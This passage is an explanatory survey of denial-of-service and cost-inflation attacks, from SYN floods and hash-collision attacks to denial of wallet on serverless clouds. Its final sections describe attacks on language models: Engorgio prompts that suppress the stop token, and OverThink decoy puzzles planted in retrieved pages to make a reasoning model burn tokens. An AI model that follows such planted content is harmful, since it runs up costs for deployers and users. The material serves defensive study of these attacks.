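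The handshake creates a different weakness, however, because after a SYN arrives, the server must store the half-open connection until the client confirms it. In a SYN flood, the attacker sends SYN packets with return addresses where no machine will answer, and each one takes a place in the server's queue until the connection times out. If the queue has B places and the timeout is T seconds, the attacker can keep it full with B/T packets per second. A queue of 128 places and a timeout of 75 seconds, plausible values for the 1990s, require only 1.7 packets per second. At 40 bytes each, that is 68 bytes per second, about 2% of what a home modem could send at the time.

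On September 6, 1996, a SYN flood hit Panix, an internet provider in New York, and disrupted its services for several days. Two hacker magazines had recently published the method. The obvious remedies, a longer queue and a shorter wait, achieve little. Making the queue ten times as long and the wait a tenth as long raises the required rate, B/T, to only about 170 packets per second, which one attacker with a modest connection can easily send.

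Daniel J. Bernstein and Eric Schenk devised a better fix that same month. With SYN cookies, the server keeps no record of the half-open connection and instead encodes what it needs to know in the 32-bit number it sends back. Five bits hold the time from a slow clock, three hold a code for the maximum packet size, and the server computes the other 24 from both sides' addresses, the clock and a secret key. When a confirmation arrives, the server subtracts one from the number it contains, repeats the computation and accepts the connection if the results match. An attacker who never saw the original number has about one chance in 17 million of guessing the 24 bits.

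With SYN cookies, the attacker's packets occupy no memory, so there is no queue to fill. However, cookies lose some detail about the connection, because three bits can express only eight packet sizes and the original design had no room for other options that the client requests. Linux therefore uses cookies only when the ordinary queue overflows. Cookies also do not help if the attacker sends enough SYN packets to fill the network link.

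### Connections that never finish

An attacker can also complete the handshake and then send very little data. Slowloris, a program that the security researcher Robert Hansen released in 2009, opens a connection, begins a web request and never finishes it. It occasionally sends another line so that the server keeps waiting. Apache, the most common web server at the time, assigned a separate worker process or thread to each connection, and a typical configuration allowed at most 256 of them. A few hundred unfinished requests could block a website while the server's processor and network link were nearly idle. Apache logged a request only after it was complete, so the operator would not find the unfinished requests in the log.

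Two variants work in the same way at later stages of a request. In a slow upload, the client announces a large amount of data, then sends it one byte at a time. In a slow read, the client requests a large file and reads the response in tiny pieces.

In all three, the server runs out of workers' time, so the number of bytes doesn't measure the harm. If an ordinary request occupies a worker for a tenth of a second, a request that stays open for five minutes displaces 3,000 ordinary ones.

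Apache's developers responded with a timeout module that enforces a minimum speed. By default, a client has 20 seconds to send its request headers and can extend this to 40 only by sending at least 500 bytes per second. Web servers such as nginx avoid the problem because one worker handles thousands of connections and an idle connection uses little memory. Operators can also limit connections from each address. This works against a single attacker, who can't spoof an address and still complete the handshake, but not against thousands of hijacked machines that each open a few connections.

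### Processor time

The attacks that come closest to exploiting computation itself rely on the difference between a program's usual and worst-case running times. Crosby and Wallach (2003) showed in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* how to trigger the worst case deliberately, using hash tables as their main example.

A hash table stores items so that a program can find them again quickly. A hash function turns each item's name, or key, into a number, which determines the "bucket" that the item goes into. Normally the keys spread out evenly and each bucket holds very few items, so storing n items takes about n steps. If all the keys land in one bucket, the program has to compare each new key with every key already there. The total number of comparisons is then

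0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

For 1,000 keys this is 499,500 comparisons, and for 90,000 it is about four billion. Doubling the number of keys roughly quadruples the work.

Programmers had long ignored the problem because random keys are extremely unlikely to all share a bucket. But an attacker can choose the keys. Crosby and Wallach used about half an hour of computing time to search for short strings that left the internal state of the hash function in the programming language Perl, version 5.6.1, unchanged. They found 46. Joining any three of these gives another string with the same property, so the 46 strings yielded 46³, or about 97,000, colliding keys of 24 characters each.

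Perl 5.6.1 needed 6,506 seconds, almost two hours, to store about 90,000 of these keys. Perl 5.8.0, which had a different hash function, stored the same keys in under two seconds. Keys built to collide in 5.8.0 took 6,838 seconds there and under two seconds in 5.6.1. The amount of data was the same, so the collisions must have caused the delay. The keys total about 2.2 megabytes, which a dial-up modem could send in roughly five minutes.

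Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for intrusions. Bro kept a hash table of which addresses had contacted which ports, and its hash function was so simple that they could work out 65,536 colliding packets directly. Bro took 44.5 minutes of processor time to handle these packets, compared with 0.86 minutes for random ones. In a live test at 16 kilobits per second, less than a modem's capacity, Bro dropped 31% of incoming packets when the attackers cycled through all the colliding packets. It dropped 71% when they first sent three-quarters of the packets and then kept repeating the rest, because Bro then had to search further along the list each time. An intruder could use this attack before breaking in so that Bro would miss the intrusion.

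Bro was already easy to overload, since it could handle only about 400 kilobits per second of ordinary SYN packets on the test machine. The collisions reduced the bandwidth an attacker needed by a factor of about 25. The attack was much weaker against Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages. Loading about 143,000 colliding addresses took 14.6 minutes instead of 10.6, an extra 1.7 milliseconds per request. An attacker must therefore find a hash table they can influence and also deliver so many colliding keys that searching the bucket takes longer than everything else the program does.

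One fix is to cap n. Apache accepts at most 100 header fields in a request by default. Even if all 100 collide, the program makes only 4,950 comparisons. Another fix is to use a data structure with a guaranteed worst case, such as a balanced tree, which needs at most about n log n comparisons. For 90,000 keys, that is roughly 1.5 million instead of four billion.

Crosby and Wallach preferred universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a large family each time it starts. The chance that any two keys collide is below a small fixed value, and an attacker who doesn't know which function was picked can't prepare collisions in advance. In their tests on short keys too numerous to fit in the processor's fast memory, a universal hash function handled 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for the crudest function they tried. Hashing is only part of a program's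 work, so the program as a whole slows down by less than this difference suggests.

Crosby and Wallach contrasted this with a web server's encryption handshake, where an attacker can make the server perform a computationally intensive decryption for every connection. Choosing a better algorithm does not remove that work. Other researchers had proposed client puzzles, which the client must solve before the server starts work. For example, the server might ask for an input whose hash begins with k zeros in binary. The client needs about 2^k attempts to find one, while the server can check it by computing a single hash. Crosby and Wallach thought that puzzles might make sense for operations that inherently require a lot of computation, but seemed unsuitable where a program is slow only because its author chose a poor algorithm.

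### The same weakness in other software

Perl's developers added random hashing in 2003, but many others did not follow. In December 2011, Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that PHP, Java, Python and several other widely used web platforms put the fields of a submitted form straight into a predictable hash table. They estimated that an attacker with a one-gigabit connection could keep about 10,000 processor cores busy with PHP requests. PHP's developers responded by limiting the number of fields, and several languages later adopted SipHash, a fast hash function with a secret key that Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Bernstein designed to prevent such attacks. Some earlier functions also used a secret key, but attackers could find inputs that collided whatever the key was.

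*Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, a guide for programmers, lists sorting routines and regular expressions as targets alongside hash tables. The popular quicksort method can take about n² steps to sort n items, instead of n log n. A regular expression is a pattern for searching or checking text, such as checking that an email address is valid. Many programs match it by trial and error, going back to try another option when one fails. If the pattern has one repetition inside another, there can be 2^(n−1) ways to divide n identical characters between them. When the next character doesn't fit, the program may try every division before giving up, which takes about 537 million attempts for 30 characters.

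Ordinary text can trigger a milder form of this by accident. In July 2016 the programmers' forum Stack Overflow was down for 34 minutes after someone posted text containing about 20,000 consecutive spaces. A pattern for trimming spaces restarted its search at each space, taking about 200 million steps in total. Engines such as Google's RE2 prevent this by following all possible matches at the same time, so running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. They give up some features to do this, such as the ability to require that a later part of the text repeat an earlier part.

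XML entity expansion uses up memory as well as processor time. XML is a text format for structured data in which a document can define abbreviations and use them to define further abbreviations. In the best-known version of the attack, the first abbreviation stands for a three-letter word, and each of the next nine stands for ten copies of the one before. The last expands to 10⁹ copies of the word, so a document of less than a kilobyte becomes three gigabytes of text, an amplification factor of more than three million.

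Many programs now refuse such definitions altogether. Expat, a widely used XML reader, instead calculates an amplification factor as it works. Since 2021, it has by default stopped processing a document once the expanded text exceeds both eight megabytes and 100 times the size of the original. The eight-megabyte minimum allows small documents to make heavy but harmless use of abbreviations.

### HTTP/2 Rapid Reset

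Rapid Reset, an attack that Google, Cloudflare and Amazon disclosed in October 2023, flooded servers with requests that took more work to handle than to send. HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol, lets a browser send many requests over one connection without waiting for each answer. Servers typically allow 100 unfinished requests per connection at a time. If each answer takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, a connection can carry at most 2,000 requests per second.

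The protocol also lets a client cancel a request, as browsers do when someone leaves a page before it finishes loading. A cancelled request no longer counts towards the limit. In a Rapid Reset attack, the client repeatedly sends a request and immediately cancels it, so it never has to wait for an answer before sending the next. The server must still read each request and set up resources for it, and may already have passed it on to another machine before processing the cancellation. Only the client's connection speed then limits how much work it can start.

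Google recorded a peak of 398 million requests per second, Cloudflare 201 million and Amazon 155 million. Cloudflare estimated that its attack came from about 20,000 machines, or about 10,000 requests per second from each. Earlier attackers needed far larger networks of hijacked devices to reach much lower rates.

Server developers fixed the flaw by counting cancellations and closing any connection with too many. The limit can't be zero, because ordinary browsers cancel requests too. In August 2025, researchers at Tel Aviv University described an attack called MadeYouReset that gets around this limit. The client sends a valid request, then a faulty message that makes the server cancel the request itself. Many servers counted only cancellations by the client, so the attack did not trigger their limits, although it wasted much the same amount of work.

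### How the factor changes with the unit

The amplification factor in bytes measures a reflection attack well, because bandwidth is what the attacker spends and what the victim runs out of. For the other attacks it is close to meaningless:

| Attack | Network bytes caused per byte sent | Effect on the resource that runs out |
|---|---|---|
| NTP reflection | 557 on average, without headers | The same, since the link fills up |
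| SYN flood | About 1 | A 40-byte packet holds a queue place for 75 seconds |
| Slowloris | Far below 1 | A few bytes a minute hold a worker indefinitely |
| Colliding keys in Perl | Close to 0 | Keys take over 3,000 times the processor time of harmless ones |
| XML entity expansion | Close to 0 | Under a kilobyte fills three gigabytes of memory |

Even in processor time alone, there is more than one reasonable way to calculate the Perl attack's amplification factor. Crosby and Wallach spent half an hour finding the strings and caused 1.8 hours of work, a factor of 3.6. But an attacker can reuse the strings on other servers running the same version of Perl without repeating the search, so the factor reaches 36 after ten attacks and rises with each further one.

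The factor can also depend on the size of the attack. In reflection it stays constant, so twice as many requests produce twice as much traffic. With n colliding keys, the attacker's data grows in proportion to n and the victim's work in proportion to n², so the work per byte rises with n. With Crosby and Wallach's 90,000 keys, each kilobyte used about three seconds of the server's processor time on average. With 9,000 keys, it would have used about 0.3 seconds. A single figure for such an attack is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the input.

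### The largest floods on record

Attackers who control enough machines don't need amplification. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a flood in November 2025 peaked at 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds. It was the largest publicly reported flood by bandwidth as of late 2026, about 100 times the size of the 2013 reflection attack on the anti-spam group Spamhaus. The traffic came from AISURU/Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million hijacked Android devices, mostly cheap television boxes. If two million devices had taken part equally, each would have sent only about 16 megabits per second.

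In December 2025 the same botnet reached 205 million web requests per second, about half the peak that Google recorded during Rapid Reset. Bandwidth and request rate have separate records because a flood of short requests can exhaust web servers while using a fraction of the bandwidth that a flood of large packets uses to fill network links.

Such attacks are cheap to order. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, found parts of the Aisuru botnet for hire at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Some victims reported losses and repair costs of tens of thousands of dollars, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The attacker may therefore spend much less than the victim loses, even though the botnet has to send every byte itself.

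The Justice Department announced that on March 19, 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, including Aisuru and KimWolf, that together had more than three million infected devices. Cloudflare suggests that this may explain why the number of attacks it saw above one terabit per second fell from 805 between April and June to 251 between July and September, but the timing makes that doubtful. Cloudflare (2026) had counted 935 such attacks in the first half of the year, which leaves only about 130 before April, so the number rose sixfold in the quarter after the operation.

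Most floods are far smaller than the record. In the third quarter, 98% of the network floods that Cloudflare blocked stayed below one gigabit per second, and 96% ended within ten minutes. According to Cloudflare, 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm an unprotected server. Its network has a capacity of 500 terabits per second across more than 330 cities, so even the record flood would use only about 6% of it. The practical fix for a victim is usually to put a network of that size in front of its servers, because no server setting can increase the capacity of the link.

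### Floods against AI companies

Apart from the attacks on DeepSeek, the best-documented case is OpenAI's. In November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had repeated outages shortly after the company announced new features. Sam Altman, its chief executive, warned of instability because demand was far higher than expected. OpenAI then reported abnormal traffic that resembled a distributed denial-of-service attack. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, and in October 2024 American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group. As with DeepSeek, the attack coincided with a rush of real users, and OpenAI did not publish figures showing how much each contributed to the outages.

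The available statistics are less informative. Yoachimik and Pacheco reported that web-request floods against a sample of leading generative AI services grew by as much as 347% from August to September 2025. They gave no absolute volumes, so the increase may have started from a low level. They also linked it to public concern about AI that September, but offered no evidence beyond the timing.

The same traffic would have taken an online shop offline just as well, because none of these floods depended on the target having a model.

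## Attacks on cloud customers' bills before LLMs

A flood of traffic takes a website offline if the site can't add capacity in time. Cloud companies such as Amazon rent out computing power that customers can increase within minutes. *Cyber-Storms Come from Clouds* (De Donno, Kavaja and colleagues, 2019) describes two relevant features from NIST's definition of cloud computing. Rapid elasticity lets customers add or release computing power as demand changes, so the supply seems unlimited. Measured service means the provider records what each customer uses and can charge for it. A customer under attack may therefore stay online and pay for the attacker's traffic.

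Many customers use an autoscaler, which adds machines when the load passes a threshold and removes them when it falls. *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism* (Cohen Gadol, 2016) gives the example of a medium-sized online shop with ten machines and 10,000 requests a minute, to which an attacker adds 20,000 more. The load on each machine triples, and without scaling it would stay that high until the attack ended. The autoscaler ends the overload in about three minutes, because it takes one minute to react and the new machines take two to start. After that, shoppers notice nothing, but the owner pays for 20 extra machines for as long as the flood continues. Amazon recommended automatic scaling as a defence against floods, and the extra cost seemed tolerable because commercial filtering costs money too.

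### Economic denial of sustainability

Christofer Hoff, chief security architect at the IT company Unisys, named this harm economic denial of sustainability (EDoS) in November 2008. He described someone who manipulates a service's usage in ways that look legitimate but "drive costs to unmanageable levels" (quoted in Cohen, 2009, *Cloud Attack*). He also wrote that the requests may come from one source or many, in volumes that seem normal, and compared the result to "death by a thousand cuts" (quoted in an email by Ramasubramanian, 2010).

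Whether a cost is sustainable depends on the victim's finances. A $40,000 bill could close a small startup but might go unnoticed at a large company.

Many engineers replied that the idea was not new. In the discussion after Cohen's post, some compared EDoS to click fraud, in which fake clicks on advertisements use up a rival's advertising budget. A participant in a 2009 thread for network operators, *Pros and Cons of Cloud Computing in dealing with DDoS*, argued that a separate term was unnecessary because ordinary floods had long run up victims' bills for network traffic. SensePost's *EDoS is the new DDoS ?* (2009) also doubted that the idea deserved an acronym, but considered the attack harder to defend against because a skilled attacker's requests would look valid.

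Hoff agreed that EDoS was "not particularly new", but complained that startups had stopped planning their capacity because they expected the cloud to handle everything. Another participant gave a better reason to treat it separately. Search companies accept responsibility for fighting click fraud, and advertisers can lose only the money they paid in advance. Amazon had accepted no such responsibility, and its customers apparently had no way to limit their spending.

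Wang, Xi and colleagues showed in *Abusing Public Third-Party Services for EDoS Attacks* that attackers can amplify an EDoS attack at very low cost by using other companies' public services.

### Fraudulent resource consumption

*Exploiting Cloud Utility Models for Profit and Ruin* (Idziorek and Tannian, 2011) described a subtler version called fraudulent resource consumption, in which an attacker uses metered resources over a long period to run up the victim's operating costs. The attacker's requests "only differ in intent but not in content" from those of honest visitors. A sudden flood of requests that forces an online shop to rent more machines could be EDoS, but it would be too conspicuous to be fraudulent resource consumption.

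In a dissertation with the same title, Idziorek (2012) contrasted this with floods of web requests that aim to disrupt a service briefly. The main example was the fee providers charge for data sent out of the cloud. At ten cents per gigabyte, one machine that downloads from a site continuously at 10 megabits per second adds about $324 to the monthly bill. A hundred such machines add about $32,400, with a combined rate of only one gigabit per second. Under the providers' terms, customers owe these charges whether or not the visitors acted in good faith.

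Since no single request identifies the attacker, Idziorek looked for unusual patterns across many requests. In experiments, attackers who hadn't seen the site's past traffic records had difficulty imitating the consistent habits of real visitors. However, Idziorek designed the attack scenarios, so the result depends on how well they represent what a determined attacker would do.

### The yo-yo attack

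In a yo-yo attack, the attacker sends a burst of traffic until the autoscaler has added machines, then stops. The customer keeps paying for the idle machines until the autoscaler removes them, and then the attacker sends the next burst. Each burst also slows the service by overloading it while new machines start up. *Yo-Yo Attack* (Sides, Bremler-Barr and Rosensweig, 2015) introduced the attack, and *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) analysed it more fully.

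Cohen Gadol, who published the two papers under the name Sides, derived formulas for the damage. Let k be the attack traffic as a multiple of normal traffic, I the time the autoscaler waits before reacting, W the time new machines need to start, and T the length of a full cycle. If the autoscaler adds all the machines it needs at once, the averages over a cycle, relative to normal, are:

- extra machines = k × (T − I)/T
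- extra load per machine = k × (I + W)/T

For the online shop, k is 2, I is one minute, W is two minutes and T is six minutes. The next table compares the result with a steady flood. All figures are averages relative to the shop's normal level.

| Attack | Attack traffic | Extra machines | Extra load per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flood, no scaling | 200% | 0% | 200% |
| Steady flood, automatic scaling | 200% | 200% | About 0% |
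| Yo-yo, machines added all at once | 100% | 167% | 100% |
| Yo-yo, machines added one at a time | 100% | About 100% | About 30% |

The yo-yo attacker sends half as much traffic as the steady flooder but causes most of the same cost, along with delays. Adding machines one at a time reduces both, but the shop would then need an hour to add 20 machines, which leaves it exposed to a steady flood for much longer.

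An attacker can also choose whether to slow the service or raise the customer's bill. Bursts that end before the autoscaler reacts add no machines, so they only slow the service. To raise the bill, the attacker can send one long burst, then short ones just often enough to stop the autoscaler from removing machines. In Cohen Gadol's example, this costs the shop as much as a steady flood but requires half the traffic, and shoppers notice almost no delay.

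Cohen Gadol tested the basic attack on a simple web server in Amazon's cloud. The server normally handled 10 requests a second, and each burst added 40 more. The number of machines rose and fell roughly as the model predicted, and responses slowed during the bursts. Errors continued for a while after each burst, possibly because clients were resending failed requests.

Newer cloud software runs applications in containers, which start faster than virtual machines. *Kubernetes Autoscaling* (Ben David and Bremler-Barr, 2021) tested whether faster starts prevent the attack. Containers on Google's cloud started in under 30 seconds, but once the existing machines were full, new machines took about two minutes to start. Bursts of 20 times the normal traffic raised the number of machines from 4 to 32. Google's system kept the extra machines for ten minutes after their containers had shut down, so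 the customer continued to pay for them.

Owners can reduce the delays by removing machines more slowly, so that they are still running when the next burst arrives, but this increases the bill. Capping the number of machines limits the bill but brings back the delays. If the shop allows at most 20 machines, a steady flood can at most double its machine costs, but each machine has to handle 1,500 requests a minute instead of 1,000 until the flood ends.

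### Denial of wallet

Customers of serverless platforms upload small programs, called functions, that run in response to events such as web requests or file uploads. In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) define denial of wallet (DoW) as "the intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that exhausts the victim's finances through inflated bills. The phrase was already in use, including in an OWASP report on serverless security, but Kelly and colleagues knew of no earlier academic analysis of the attack.

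The basic serverless bill is:

cost = requests × duration × memory × price

Duration is in seconds, memory is the number of gigabytes reserved for the function, and the price is per gigabyte-second. At the time, providers charged for running time in steps of 100 milliseconds. They also charge a small fee per request and give each customer a free allowance.

The attack patterns that Kelly and colleagues list mostly increase either how long a function runs or how many requests it receives. An attacker can make a function run longer by using the regular-expression and XML attacks that once froze web servers, or by uploading very large files. Functions usually stop after a time limit, most commonly five minutes, but the customer pays for the time they run until then. The developer normally sets a fixed amount of memory, except on Microsoft's platform, where large inputs may make a function use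 more.

An attacker can increase the number of requests by flooding the functions or by using what Kelly and colleagues call leeches, programs that keep triggering functions slowly for months. Leeches can run on many hijacked machines at once. Attackers can also trigger functions by registering many fake accounts and using them to upload profile pictures and browse the site.

### What the simulations measured

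Kelly and colleagues built their test system from four desktop computers, one running the open-source serverless platform OpenFaaS and three for launching attacks. A program calculated what the platform's usage would cost at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM prices, so the tests didn't require paying a cloud provider. In one test, a single attacking machine flooded an unprotected function for an hour and triggered it more than 130,000 times. Limiting requests from each address greatly reduced the effect of an attack from one machine.

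The best-known loss figures come from a calculation instead of an attack on this system. Kelly and colleagues first ran a real function on Amazon's Lambda service that shrank uploaded images to thumbnails, with 512 megabytes of memory. An image about the size of an iPhone X photograph took 2.95 seconds. They then calculated the cost of 1,000 hijacked machines sending 2,000 such requests an hour each. Over a 30-day month, this gives:

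- 1,000 × 2,000 × 720 hours = 1.44 billion requests
- 1.44 billion × 2.95 seconds × 0.5 gigabytes = 2.12 billion gigabyte-seconds

The estimated loss was roughly $40,000 a month, which implies a price of about $0.000019 per gigabyte-second, including fees. Each request costs the victim only about three-thousandths of a cent. The loss would total between $400,000 and $500,000 over a year, and 10,000 machines could cause that yearly loss in a month. Google's prices produced the largest bill and Microsoft's the smallest.

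The measured running times also show how much an upload limit matters. The next table applies the same implied price to 1.44 billion requests with images of different sizes.

| Image width and height | Average running time | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 540 pixels | 0.24 seconds | $3,300 |
| 1,080 pixels | 0.38 seconds | $5,100 |
| 2,160 pixels | 1.06 seconds | $14,300 |
| 4,320 pixels | 2.95 seconds | $40,000 |
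| 8,640 pixels | 9.89 seconds | $134,000 |

Accepting the largest images instead of only the smallest could therefore multiply a developer's bill by about 40 for the same number of requests. A request that ran until it reached a five-minute time limit would cost about 100 times as much as one with an iPhone photograph.

### Why slow attacks pass defences against floods

An attacker has to exceed the victim's capacity at a particular moment to deny service, but a bill adds up over a month, so the timing of the requests hardly matters. The 130,000 calls in the one-hour test would cost the same if they arrived once every 20 seconds for 30 days. A firewall that limits requests per minute from each address would stop the hour-long flood but not the same calls spread over a month.

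Operators can't set the limit very low without blocking honest customers during busy periods. Some firewalls adjust their limits to recent traffic, but an attacker can push those limits up by increasing the request rate gradually. Limits on total traffic don't help much either. The 1,000 machines in the calculation would together send about 556 requests a second, far fewer than the 10,000 that Amazon's gateway for such functions could accept. If the operator lowers the total limit, the attacker's requests can use it up and shut out honest users, which turns the attack into an ordinary denial of service.

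The argument is sound, but the attack in the $40,000 example is not very stealthy. Each machine would send a request every 1.8 seconds, uploading 48,000 photographs a day, far more than any real person. A daily limit of 1,000 uploads per address would reduce the monthly bill to about $800. The owner would also see charges of more than $1,300 a day. A single slow attacker would be much harder to notice but would do little harm, since 130,000 thumbnail requests cost less than $4. Kelly and colleagues conclude that an effective attack has to use many machines.

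They also describe a harm beyond a larger bill. A company could secretly send fake traffic to a competing startup, which would mistake it for growth and borrow money to expand. When the traffic stopped, the startup would have debts and few real customers. This is plausible, but they give no example of it happening.

Later researchers also described attacks on chains of functions. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where one function triggers others, which may trigger more. If each function calls three others and the chain has four levels, one request causes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 billable runs, and only the first counts towards a limit on incoming requests.

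### How the four terms overlap

Kelly and colleagues consider denial of wallet unique to serverless computing. *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (Lavi, Brodt and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to cloud applications in general and classes it as an attack on availability that exhausts the budget. That classification fits once the money runs out and the service stops. Until then, the owner loses money but users can still get the service.

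The original definitions of EDoS and denial of wallet differ more clearly in scope than in outcome. EDoS covers any metered cloud service, while denial of wallet covers only serverless functions. Dorsett and colleagues try to separate the terms by outcome, writing that EDoS makes a service unavailable and denial of wallet makes its owner insolvent. This distinction does not hold, because they also write that EDoS often leaves performance unaffected.

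The table applies the original definitions to five cases, assuming that the cost is more than the victim can sustain.

| Case | EDoS | Fraudulent resource consumption | Yo-yo attack | Denial of wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious flood makes a shop rent 20 extra machines for a week | Yes | No | No | No |
| A hundred machines quietly download a site's videos for months | Yes | Yes | No | No |
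| Bursts make a shop add and remove machines every six minutes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Leeches trigger a thumbnail function for months | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A mistake in honest software sends millions of billable requests | No | No | No | No |

The last case involves no attacker, although the bill is the same.

### The empty S3 bucket

In spring 2024, software engineer Maciej Pocwierz created a bucket, or storage area, on Amazon's S3 service to test a document-indexing system for a client. Two days later, the bill was over $1,300. According to Slashdot's *How an Empty S3 Bucket Can Make Your AWS Bill Explode*, he found that the bucket had received nearly 100 million upload requests in one day, or about 1,160 per second.

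*How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode* (Willison, 2024) explains that the requests were accidental, because the bucket had the same name as a placeholder in widely used software. Amazon rejected the unauthorised requests but charged Pocwierz for them anyway. At the standard price of $5 per million upload requests, 100 million would cost $500, so that day's request charges account for less than half the bill. Willison pointed out that anyone who knew a bucket's name could run up its owner's bill on purpose. Amazon refunded Pocwierz as an exception.

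Amazon's cloud division, AWS, then changed its charging and linked the change to a customer's report (AWS, 2024). It announced the change on May 13 and completed it in all regions by August 19, according to its *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes* (2024). Bucket owners no longer pay request or bandwidth charges when S3 denies access to someone outside their own account or organisation. According to AWS's *Billing for Amazon S3 error responses*, owners still generally pay for successful requests and for many other requests that fail because of the sender's error.

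In the 2009 thread for network operators, one participant had proposed a similar solution, a contract that kept attack traffic off the customer's bill. Excluding traffic from the bill works for rejected requests because Amazon's system has already identified them as unauthorised. It is much harder for fraudulent resource consumption, where the provider serves every request successfully and can't tell which visitors mean harm.

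### How often anyone has used these attacks

Researchers have written about attacks on cloud bills for years but have documented few. The blogger behind Perils of Parallel knew of no actual case of EDoS when writing *How to Blow Up a Cloud* in 2009. In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack. Dorsett and colleagues searched the academic literature in March 2025, found only ten studies that met their standards, and described real-world data as exceptionally scarce.

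They also surveyed cybersecurity and network professionals in Australia. All had heard of distributed denial of service, but only 13.6% were familiar with denial of wallet, and none could confirm whether their organisation had been a victim. This is weak evidence of how common the attacks are, since most respondents would not have known what to look for. Dorsett and colleagues do not give the sample size in their review. It may have been very small, since 13.6% matches three people out of 22, and the 22.7% who said they assessed the financial risks of serverless functions matches five.

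Dorsett and colleagues suggest that attacks go unreported because victims mistake them for ordinary traffic or keep quiet to protect their reputation. Both explanations are plausible, but they would fit equally well whether attacks were common or almost nonexistent. Their main real-world example is the S3 case, which they present as a way for an attacker to add up to $1,300 a day to a bill. But Pocwierz's bill was an accident, and the $1,300 was the total after two days.

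Unwanted requests can clearly raise a cloud customer's bill. The S3 accident did so, and researchers have carried out yo-yo attacks on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Evidence about attackers' behaviour is missing. Someone who floods a website can demand a ransom to stop, and everyone can see that the site is down. An attacker who quietly raises a bill gains nothing directly, and the provider may refund the victim. A competitor or someone with a personal grudge would still have a motive, but the range of motives is narrower than for ordinary floods.

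The lack of real cases also limits what is known about detection. DoWNet, a system by Kelly and colleagues, turns traffic records into images and classifies them. Dorsett and colleagues report that it was 97.98% accurate. Researchers in this field rely heavily on simulated traffic, which may be easier to classify than real traffic. Accuracy near 98% can also mean many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one in 1,000 traffic samples were malicious and the system correctly classified 98% of both malicious and harmless samples, about 20 of every 21 alarms would be false.

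## Prompts that make a model write far too much

Attackers who target a cloud customer's bill usually have to send more requests to do more harm. On an LLM service they can also raise the cost of each request, because the input does not fix the length of the answer. Over-generation is output far longer than the task needs, which happens when the model reasons needlessly or fails to stop. Even without an attacker, reasoning models sometimes write long, repetitive working for a sum as simple as 2 + 3.

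### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Zhang and colleagues classify over-generation by whether the extra text still serves the original task and whether the model is still on course to stop. In overthinking, both are true, but much of the text is redundant. In unbounded drift, at least one is false, and the model may loop until the output cap ends the request. Length alone doesn't distinguish the two, because a loop may hit a low cap after 500 tokens, while overthinking can run to 20,000.

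Researchers understand drift better than overthinking. Once a model has repeated a passage, it quickly becomes more likely to repeat it again, so the loop sustains itself. Parts of the network that copy earlier text contribute to this loop. Overthinking is harder to explain because it looks like ordinary reasoning taken too far.

Two yes-or-no criteria allow four combinations, but the survey names only two:

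| What the model writes | On the user's task? | Able to stop? | Class in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 2 + 3 five times, then answers | Yes | Yes | Overthinking |
| Solves a puzzle planted in a web page, then answers the user's question | No | Yes | Overthinking |
| Keeps re-examining its own reasoning and never answers | Yes | No | Unbounded drift |
| Repeats one phrase until the cap | No | No | Unbounded drift |

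Zhang and colleagues classify mixed cases by what mainly keeps the model writing. In the two middle rows, they follow the second criterion. It also matters more for cost, because an overthinking model would eventually stop even without a cap, while a drifting one keeps writing until it reaches the cap.

### From sponge examples to Engorgio

In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to maximise the energy or time a neural network uses. Some hardware saves work by skipping calculations with zeros, so an input that makes more of the network's internal values non-zero takes more energy to process. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) note that sponge examples were designed for translation systems and don't carry over directly to today's LLMs.

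Other attacks on translation software delayed the token that ends a sentence, which pushed translations towards their maximum length. Engorgio, an attack from late 2024, applied this idea to LLMs. At every step a model gives each possible token a raw score, or logit z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of stopping = e^(z of the end-of-sequence token) / sum of e^z over all tokens

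Engorgio searches for a prompt that lowers the end-of-sequence token's logit relative to those of other tokens, which makes the model less likely to stop. If the probability of stopping were the same at every step, the average answer length in tokens would be one divided by that probability. Lowering it from 1 in 400 to 1 in 10,000 would therefore lengthen the average answer from 400 tokens to 10,000.

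This search requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each change to the prompt affects the scores. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and observe the response. Miao and colleagues add that the search is unstable because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, and one unexpected token can send the answer in a direction the attacker never optimised for. The same problem affects a 2024 attack by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, designed to make a model repeat a short greeting 24 times. When Miao and colleagues tried Engorgio prompts on a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, answers to school mathematics questions grew by only a third, from 424 to 569 tokens.

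### Puzzles hidden in retrieved text

An attacker can also make a model overthink other people's requests. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) describes an attacker who adds a decoy, a harmless puzzle that takes a lot of reasoning, to a web page, document or code repository that a chatbot or coding assistant will retrieve. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model works through the puzzle in its reasoning tokens and then answers the question correctly. The user therefore sees nothing wrong, while the deployer pays for the extra reasoning.

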